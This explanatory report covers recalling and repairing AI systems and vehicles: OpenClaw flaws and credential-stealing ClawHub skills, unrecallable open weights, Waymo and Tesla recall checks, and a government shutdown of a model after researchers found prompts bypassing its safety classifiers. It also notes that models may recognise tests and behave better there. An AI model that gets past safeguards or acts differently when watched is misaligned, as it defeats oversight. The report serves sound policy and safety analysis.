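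| Downloaded weights | Nobody has to tell the developer where the files are | Publish a notice and a corrected model, and ask hosting sites to remove the old one |

Contracts can solve much of the problem with cloud firms and integrators if the developer signs them before anything goes wrong, but they work less well further down the chain. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Moonshot had announced a dangerous fault in the base model before then, Cursor's users could have read the warning without realising that it applied to them.

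Derivatives take more work to fix. Suppose a law firm has fine-tuned the office agent's model by training it further on the firm's own contracts. Installing the corrected weights would erase that training. The firm would have to fine-tune the new model and test it again, since the extra training could bring the fault back. According to longform.social, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Many probably have few users, but a fault in Qwen could still require thousands of separate repairs.

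### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's computer or a rented server, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can run commands and handle files and passwords. Its maintainers can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's machine.

They also have no list of the machines running OpenClaw. Security firms scan the internet for its control panel, but this finds only copies exposed to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 of these on 31 January. In early February, SecurityScorecard found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents, cites a count of more than 500,000 in late March, while ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw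 Could Lead to Data Theft* gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000 for a later date. Because the methods differ, these figures do not establish a rise and then a fall, and anyone planning a recall would have known the number of exposed copies only to within a factor of about eight.

Many of the exposed agents had serious flaws. On 3 February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reported that more than 17,500 had CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in control panels that stored users' keys to AI services. SecurityScorecard found 12,812 copies on which an attacker could run commands remotely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many copies were out of date although patches existed. In April the maintainers fixed four more flaws, together called Claw Chain, which an attacker could combine to steal data and plant a back door. The worst scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

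Even careful users would have struggled to keep up. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day, and 150 arrived while the maintainers were still merging patches for the previous 73. The total reached 602 by 15 May, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). The software seems to have improved since then. An audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, published in September, confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, and the maintainers fixed all those that needed action (ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026)), though the fixes protect only the users who install them.

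In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to measure how many owners of exposed machines later update Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. For each of five known flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later ran a fixed one. By comparison, American owners get about 65% of recalled vehicles repaired.

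The true share of Ollama users who updated is probably higher. A computer that changes its internet address looks like one machine leaving and another arriving, and 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day. People who leave a server open to the internet may also be less careful than most. Still, if the office agent's self-hosting customers updated at the 2.90% rate, their copies would misdirect 1.94 files a day instead of two.

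Xu and colleagues also found that the five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belonged to cloud or hosting firms. These firms know how to contact their customers, so they could pass on a warning to people the software's maintainers cannot identify. The maintainers can also choose safer default settings, though this mainly helps new installations. Censys found that OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default, while SecurityScorecard blamed its default settings for opening it to the internet.

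### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's users add abilities with "skills", which are mostly text files that tell the agent how to do a task. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one on ClawHub, the public registry. In early 2026 the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and it later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew (*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026)). By 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). These skills stole passwords, keys to AI services, and cryptocurrency wallets.

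ClawHub now checks every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. It blocks skills rated malicious, adds a warning to suspicious ones and rescans everything daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, confirms that ClawHub removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns. But deleted skills stayed in ClawHub's public backup on GitHub, which many people were copying for their own use (OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*).

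The scanners also miss a lot. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub listed 65,175 skills by June, and that its three scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills all three had checked. Two reviewers also judged 180 skills for the study, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those the reviewers thought needed a closer look. That is a much looser standard than being malicious, so the scanners may do better on outright malware.

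Removing a skill from the registry does not remove it from agents that have already installed it. OpenClaw could compare its installed skills with a public list of malicious ones each time it starts, and disable any match. This would work much like a recall, without giving the maintainers general control of users' machines. An attacker could change one character in a new copy to avoid an exact match, but the copies already installed would still match the list.

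### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Model weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original without any connection to the developer. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which a gigabit connection could copy in about three hours. Forkast points out that anyone can mirror the weights and run them on machines cut off from the internet.

A developer's remaining options depend on whether the people with copies want the fault removed. If a downloaded office agent misdirects files, its owner has good reason to install a correction, so a clear security notice may be enough. If the model helps with cyberattacks, an attacker will prefer the old version and may learn from the notice which version to keep.

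Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which stops casual downloads. Deletion is most useful in the first hours, before many people have copies. Later, someone with a copy can upload the model again under another name.

A licence can require users to install safety updates or stop using a withdrawn version, but the developer can enforce it only against users it can find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These agreements are presumably meant to make money, but they would also give the developer a list of its biggest users to contact in an emergency.

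Cloud providers can refuse to serve a model, which matters most for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most of its users depend on a hosting firm. If the main firms dropped it, casual users would lose access, but a determined attacker could rent servers and load the files privately. Refusal would do very little to limit a small model that runs on a laptop.

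Safeguards are also easy to remove. The House committee estimates that stripping them from a recent open-weight model by the Chinese developer Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

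### What Moonshot removed before release

A developer cannot recall an open model, so it has to do most of the safety work before release. Moonshot did some of this work for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks. Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model had three attempts to make the target program run code that the model chose.

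A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model was still much better at hacking than the one it replaced. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download V4.1-Flash instead.

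Moonshot's rule was that an open release should not advance the limits of hacking by AI, so K3.1 Pro had to be less capable at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not aim to make the model harmless. The rule is a sensible minimum, but it ties the safety of open models to whatever closed developers release. If they release a dangerous model, the rule allows an open model nearly as dangerous three months later, and nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

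### The case for open weights

The same lack of control protects users from losing access to a model. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that ran downloaded models could keep working. The House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would not disable the copies that foreign companies already have.

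Owners of a downloaded model can also repair it themselves. A hospital that finds a fault in its agent can add a filter or retrain the model that week, even if the developer disagrees, has other priorities or has gone out of business. Public code also lets outsiders look for faults, which is one reason OpenClaw accumulated so many advisories. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model after the July 2026 break-in supports this.

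These benefits go mostly to organisations with capable engineers, and the Ollama figures suggest that many other users never install even a ready-made patch. The argument for open weights is strongest when a fault mainly hurts the people who chose to run the model. It is weaker when the danger is the model's hacking skills, because the victims did not choose to run the model and cannot patch the attacker's copy.

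### How long it would take to remove Chinese models

The House committee's report, written jointly with the House's select committee on China, examines American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two Republican chairmen compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. However, the chairmen's foreword mentions only "months of work" for the models themselves.

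DoorDash's experience fits the shorter estimate. The food delivery company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It expected to need six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

DoorDash knew what it was running, though. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so there are no sales records to search. Across the economy, finding the models could take longer than replacing them, especially inside products like Cursor's. The whole process could therefore take years, but the three companies in the report provide little direct evidence of that.

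### Records that a recall would need

The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" for buyers, listing which models a product contains and where they came from. If it included a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each version, an owner could check in minutes whether a file is the recalled version.

A hash matches only exact copies of a model. Fine-tuning the model changes the hash, and so does compressing the weights to fit a smaller machine. Recall records would therefore also have to list each model's derivatives. Hugging Face lets people name the model they started from when they upload a derivative, but this is optional, and private derivatives never appear there. A developer could also publish a short test for the fault, which owners could run on any model regardless of its name.

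Identifying agents while they are working would also be useful. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session. People who deal with the system could use the ID to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact to shut it down. If the office agent's emails carried such an ID, the stranger who received the wrong contract could report the mistake to someone able to act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes IDs.

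The main objections concern privacy and cost. An ID that stays the same across websites would let companies track the person behind the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and other researchers, discusses this risk and the danger of concentrating power in whoever collects the information. Temporary IDs would reduce tracking if only the agent's host could link them to a customer, and only after a complaint.

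Giving each task its own ID would mean 14.6 billion IDs a year for the office agent alone. Storing them would be cheap, at about 40 gigabytes a day if each record took a kilobyte. Checking that the contact details are correct would cost much more. People can easily leave IDs out of open-source agents, so IDs would work only if banks, mail services and others treated agents without them more cautiously.

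A registry of organisations that deploy agents would be smaller than a registry of running copies. It could help developers reach deployers during a recall, as vehicle registration helps carmakers reach owners, but a public list of who runs which version would show attackers where to find unpatched agents. A private registry limited to organisations whose agents can move money or handle other people's records would carry less risk. Cloud and hosting firms already have contact details for other deployers and could forward a recall notice without telling the developer who received it.

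## Checking that the fix worked

An update can reach every copy of an agent without removing the danger. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in every affected car, and Tesla installed its Autopilot fix in nearly 99% of the cars it recalled. In both cases, NHTSA later opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo explained in its recall filing that, after this release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The fault came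 from the new predictions and the older feature together, so a test of the predictions alone might not have revealed it.

The filing gives this sequence for 2025:

- **20 August:** Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September.
- **22 September:** A car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then passes it. Waymo's own monitoring picks this up, and the company later identifies it as the first known event.
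- **October:** Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a correction.
- **30 October:** A safety committee decides to release the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs the hotfix in stages.
- **2 December:** A second committee reviews the risk, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decides on a recall.
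- **10 December:** Waymo files recall 25E084 for 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Its five-day reporting deadline started only with the decision of 2 December, more than a month after it had ordered the hotfix. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether a fix existed and whether the company would file a recall for it.

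### Violations after the fix

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November 2025, the district complained to Waymo of 19 violations. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence of whether the hotfix worked, because Waymo had only begun to install it that day.

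Later violations are harder to explain. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The total reached 24 by mid-January.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, describes one of these cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

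The hotfix addressed an error in which a car's software registered it as blocking a bus when it wasn't. It could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the violation of 12 January, which followed a person's mistake but put the children at the kerb in the same danger.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March. It later added a 25 March incident to the investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026) and was still investigating in November. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

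On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will assess the remedy and the causes of the later incidents and could lead to a new or wider recall. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

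The hotfix may have reduced the rate of Waymo school bus incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the hotfix covers some 36 school weeks. If NHTSA had counted 12 incidents before the fix and 13 after, the number per school week would have fallen by almost three-quarters. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) noted.

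Waymo's reply, if complete, is fairly good evidence of an improvement. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the Austin district counted 1.5 violations a week in November 2025. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and Waymo's statement. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without an incident rule out rates above 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees it and writes the ticket. The improvement may also have come from later updates rather than the hotfix. In that case, the recall remedy was inadequate, and Waymo fixed the defect later without disclosing that in a recall.

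### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA raised that question about Tesla in 2024. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars (recall 23V838) because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse.

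The over-the-air remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control and notices that both are off
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
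- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models

NHTSA opened its query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, after 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path. In six, it lost grip, and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. The one-pull option was meant to prevent that last kind of crash, but it was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could switch it on and off while driving. When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the remedy, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

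Tesla had also released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, but did not include them in the recall. NHTSA asked why, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). If a firm repairs a safety defect partly through ordinary updates, the official record describes only part of the repair.

Twenty crashes among two million cars mean little without the distance driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the remedy. Comparing these two groups is better than comparing different years, because both drive in the same weather and traffic. But the groups may still differ, since a car that gets the update late may belong to someone who rarely drives.

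NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding from the query, more than two and a half years after opening it. Tesla had installed the remedy in 90% of the cars by the first quarterly report and in 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures support Smith's forecast that over-the-air recalls would be nearly complete, but the report does not include crashes in repaired cars.

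### Comparing incidents before and after

Suppose a fleet has 12 incidents before a fix and 5 after it, over equal distances. If the fix did nothing, each of the 17 incidents was as likely to fall in one period as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance that 5 or fewer fall in the second period is

(1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) ÷ 2¹⁷ = 9,402 ÷ 131,072 ≈ 0.07

where each number in the bracket counts the ways to place 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the 17 incidents after the fix. This is the one-sided *p*-value. A useless fix would produce a drop at least this large about one time in 14, so statisticians would not normally treat it as proof. The 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of 88% to a rise of 27%. With 4 incidents afterwards instead of 5, *p* would be about 0.04.

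If exposure differs between the periods, the coin is no longer fair. The chance that any one incident falls after the fix becomes

*q* = *E*₂ ÷ (*E*₁ + *E*₂)

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the distances driven, or tasks done, before and after. The same 12 and 5 incidents can then mean very different things:

| Exposure after the fix, compared with before | Chance of 5 or fewer incidents after the fix if it did nothing |
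|---|---|
| Half as much | 48% |
| The same | 7% |
| Twice as much | 0.2% |

Total mileage is often the wrong measure of exposure. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, but a car on a freeway at midnight has no chance of passing a school bus. The fleet also keeps growing. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars and its November 2026 recalls covered 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, as Rivers reported. If each car met as many buses as before, a constant number of violations would mean that violations per bus encountered had fallen by about a third.

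School holidays can also make a fix look more effective than it was. Austin's count rose by five in the eight weeks between 20 November and mid-January. That is about 0.6 a week, nearly 60% below the earlier rate of 1.5. But if holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the rate was one per school week, a fall of only a third.

Reporting varies even more. Austin's bus cameras record every illegal pass, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching, as Koopman points out. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents around its buses, which could mean Waymo drives better there or that nobody is recording. Publicity can also raise the number of reports. Suppose the office agent's developer announces the misdirected files, and customers start to report four in five instead of one in five. If a patch then cut the errors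 from 40 a day to 20, complaints would still double from 8 a day to 16.

Firms also tend to act after an unusually bad spell, and the next spell would probably be better even without a fix. The developer can allow for this by leaving out the incidents that prompted the investigation, or by comparing the period after the fix with a longer period before the investigation.

A staged release avoids most of these problems if the developer chooses the groups at random. Suppose the patched office agent handles half of the tasks on the developer's servers for two days and the old version handles the rest. The old version would send about 30 files to strangers in that time and, at one report for every five errors, should produce about six complaints. If the patched version produces none, a useless patch would have had a 1 ÷ 2⁶, or 1.6%, chance of producing that split. Mileage, season and publicity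 affect both groups equally. But the developer would knowingly allow those 30 errors, at an assumed cost of $150,000, so it should end the trial as soon as the result is clear.

Complaints alone can be enough to show whether a fix worked when users are sure to notice the fault. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into loss of steering control in Teslas after an over-the-air recall and a fall in owners' complaints, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* (2026). Customers are far less likely to notice that an AI agent has misdirected a file than drivers are to notice a steering failure.

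### Testing a repaired agent

The developer should keep the faulty version to check that the test can detect the fault. Under the earlier assumptions, when two contacts share a name, the office agent picks the wrong one in about one in 1,000 tasks. The old version should therefore make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 test tasks with shared names. If it makes none, the test does not reproduce the fault, and a perfect score for the new version is not evidence that the fix worked. If the old version fails as expected and the new one makes no mistakes, the new error rate is probably below one in 10,000 such tasks, a tenth of the old rate.

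The developer needs to keep everything a full rollback would require, not just the old weights, and prevent customers from accessing it. NHTSA's comparison of Teslas with and without the remedy also depended on access to the old behaviour.

Some test cases should stay hidden from the engineers who write the fix. Kutasov and colleagues found that corrective training can improve scores on cases like the training examples without changing much else. An outside tester could hold the hidden cases and tell the developer only how many the agent failed. Even that count reveals something about the cases if the developer adjusts the agent and tries again, so the tester needs to replace them periodically.

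Outside testers also need enough trials and realistic conditions. The Austin district readily provided buses, but even 100 correct stops in four hours would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%. Testing in a car park also leaves out the traffic, the children and possibly the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer in January.

Testing an AI agent is also harder than testing most cars, because the model may recognise a test and behave better in it than at work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, both from late 2026, report that recent models often suspect or recognise that they are being tested. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behaviour into its diesel cars, using software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers found the higher emissions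 by measuring the exhaust on the road.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more for some faults than others. The office agent probably confuses two Annas whether or not it suspects a test, though suspicion might make it check more carefully. If the fault is deception or sabotage, a clean result from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence that the fix worked. The developer can replay real tasks with tools that record each action without carrying it out, and compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so live monitoring should count for more than any test score. A rule in the harness is easier to verify because it works the same way whatever the model believes.

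### When to close a recall and when to reopen it

American rules require carmakers to report how many vehicles they have repaired, but not to show that the repair reduced the danger. A regulator of agents could improve on this by requiring each progress report to also include the number of incidents in repaired copies and how much those copies were used. The regulator could then use five questions to decide whether to close a recall.

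| Question | Close the recall when | Reopen it when |
|---|---|---|
| Has the fix reached the fleet? | Nearly all active copies have it, counting those the developer cannot reach as unrepaired | More old copies turn out to be running than the developer reported |
| Does it work in tests? | The faulty version fails hidden cases and the repaired version passes them | An outside tester reproduces the fault in a repaired copy |
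| Has the harm stopped in use? | The upper bound on its rate is below a limit set in advance, over a period that includes the risky conditions | The rate goes above the limit |
| Could another cause do the same harm? | Investigators have explained every incident since the fix | An incident has a cause that the fix does not cover |
| Will it last? | Users cannot switch it off, and every new release has to pass a test for the fault | A later update weakens or removes part of it |

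Covering the risky conditions would take Waymo at least one full school term. For the office agent, a month would cover the payroll run and most other regular work. If customers report one error in five, a month without complaints about tasks run on the developer's servers is equivalent to 180 million clean tasks. The upper bound on the error rate is then one misdirected file in 60 million tasks, or one every two days, compared with 30 a day before the patch.

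The developer can also use that bound to set the limit for reopening. At one misdirected file every two days, the developer should expect about three complaints a month. Seven or more would come by chance in only about 3% of months, so seven is a reasonable limit. If the old fault came back in full, complaints would reach seven in just over a day. Staff should still investigate every complaint, since the first one may reveal a new cause.

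The choice of limit also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In December 2025, Waymo said it believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. After the first violations that followed the update, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse. People pass Austin's school buses illegally more than 7,000 times a year, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often people and Waymo's cars each meet a stopped bus. Even if Waymo's cars did better than people, that would not show that the defect was gone. A regulator can reasonably hold a fleet to a stricter standard than human drivers if one software change can correct every car.

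An interim restriction should normally stay in place until the fix has passed these checks, but a complete ban would keep the developer from collecting evidence that the fix works. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Had it agreed, its cars would have met very few school buses, and nobody could have told from their record whether the hotfix worked. Koopman mentions the better option of putting safety drivers in the cars, who could have stopped a car from passing a bus and recorded each time they had to step in. The office agent's developer could similarly have a person approve each attachment when two contacts share a name, and count how often that person corrects the agent.

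## Government orders to withdraw a model

No American law lets a regulator recall an AI model the way NHTSA can recall a car. In June 2026, the US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5, and customers lost access to the model for 19 days. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked work on cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release it, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign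 military intelligence*.

By Thursday, Amazon researchers had found a series of prompts that got past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with senior officials, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

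The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to a model unprecedented. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

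Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order barred anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address gives a rough location but not citizenship, so a French student in Boston would have looked like an American customer. Each mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so a complete shutdown was the only quick way to comply.

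Export rules work well for machines shipped to a few named buyers but poorly for a model that Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein points out that the rules could also hinder repairs, because barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce could probably have issued a narrower order at the start by attaching a list of approved organisations to its first letter, since Anthropic already knew who the Glasswing members were. On 26 June Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on such a list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. A developer can make a narrower order easier by verifying its most important customers before any order arrives.

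### What the government said

Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only orally.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

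In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on an assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Jassy had contacted the White House, and he attributed the technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

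The letter's concern about foreign spies and Sacks's concern about a bypass are compatible if officials feared that spies would use the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

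### The dispute over the evidence

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. They disagree about what the researchers obtained.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Sacks described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

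Anthropic gave a much milder description after the dispute ended. It said Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this account is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, because they could still use Kimi, a Chinese model not subject to an American order.

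Anthropic also explained how someone could get past its classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. As a safety margin, it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. A minor jailbreak gets a request of this kind past the classifiers but doesn't unlock the harmful abilities they are meant to block. Anthropic classes every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

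The comparison with other models is the best public evidence on either side, because it names the models and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. However, it covers only the requests Amazon's researchers made. Officials could reasonably worry that a technique that worked on a borderline request would also work on a dangerous one. Testing that would require trying the technique on a range of harmful tasks. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI's researchers did believe the old safeguards were that strong, the case for withdrawing the model was weak.

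The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details beyond a request to remove the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model that afternoon but been willing to repair it, and officials may have thought he was refusing to do either.

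The dispute was harder to settle because the companies and the government had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic and the government were also already in conflict, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Sacks denied that this conflict was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government could have defended the order more easily against suspicions of revenge if it had published evidence for it.

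### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate is less protective against someone who can keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts:

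1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts and suspend the accounts behind them. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to do this.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but gave no figure for them, so outsiders cannot tell how much useful work the fix disrupts.

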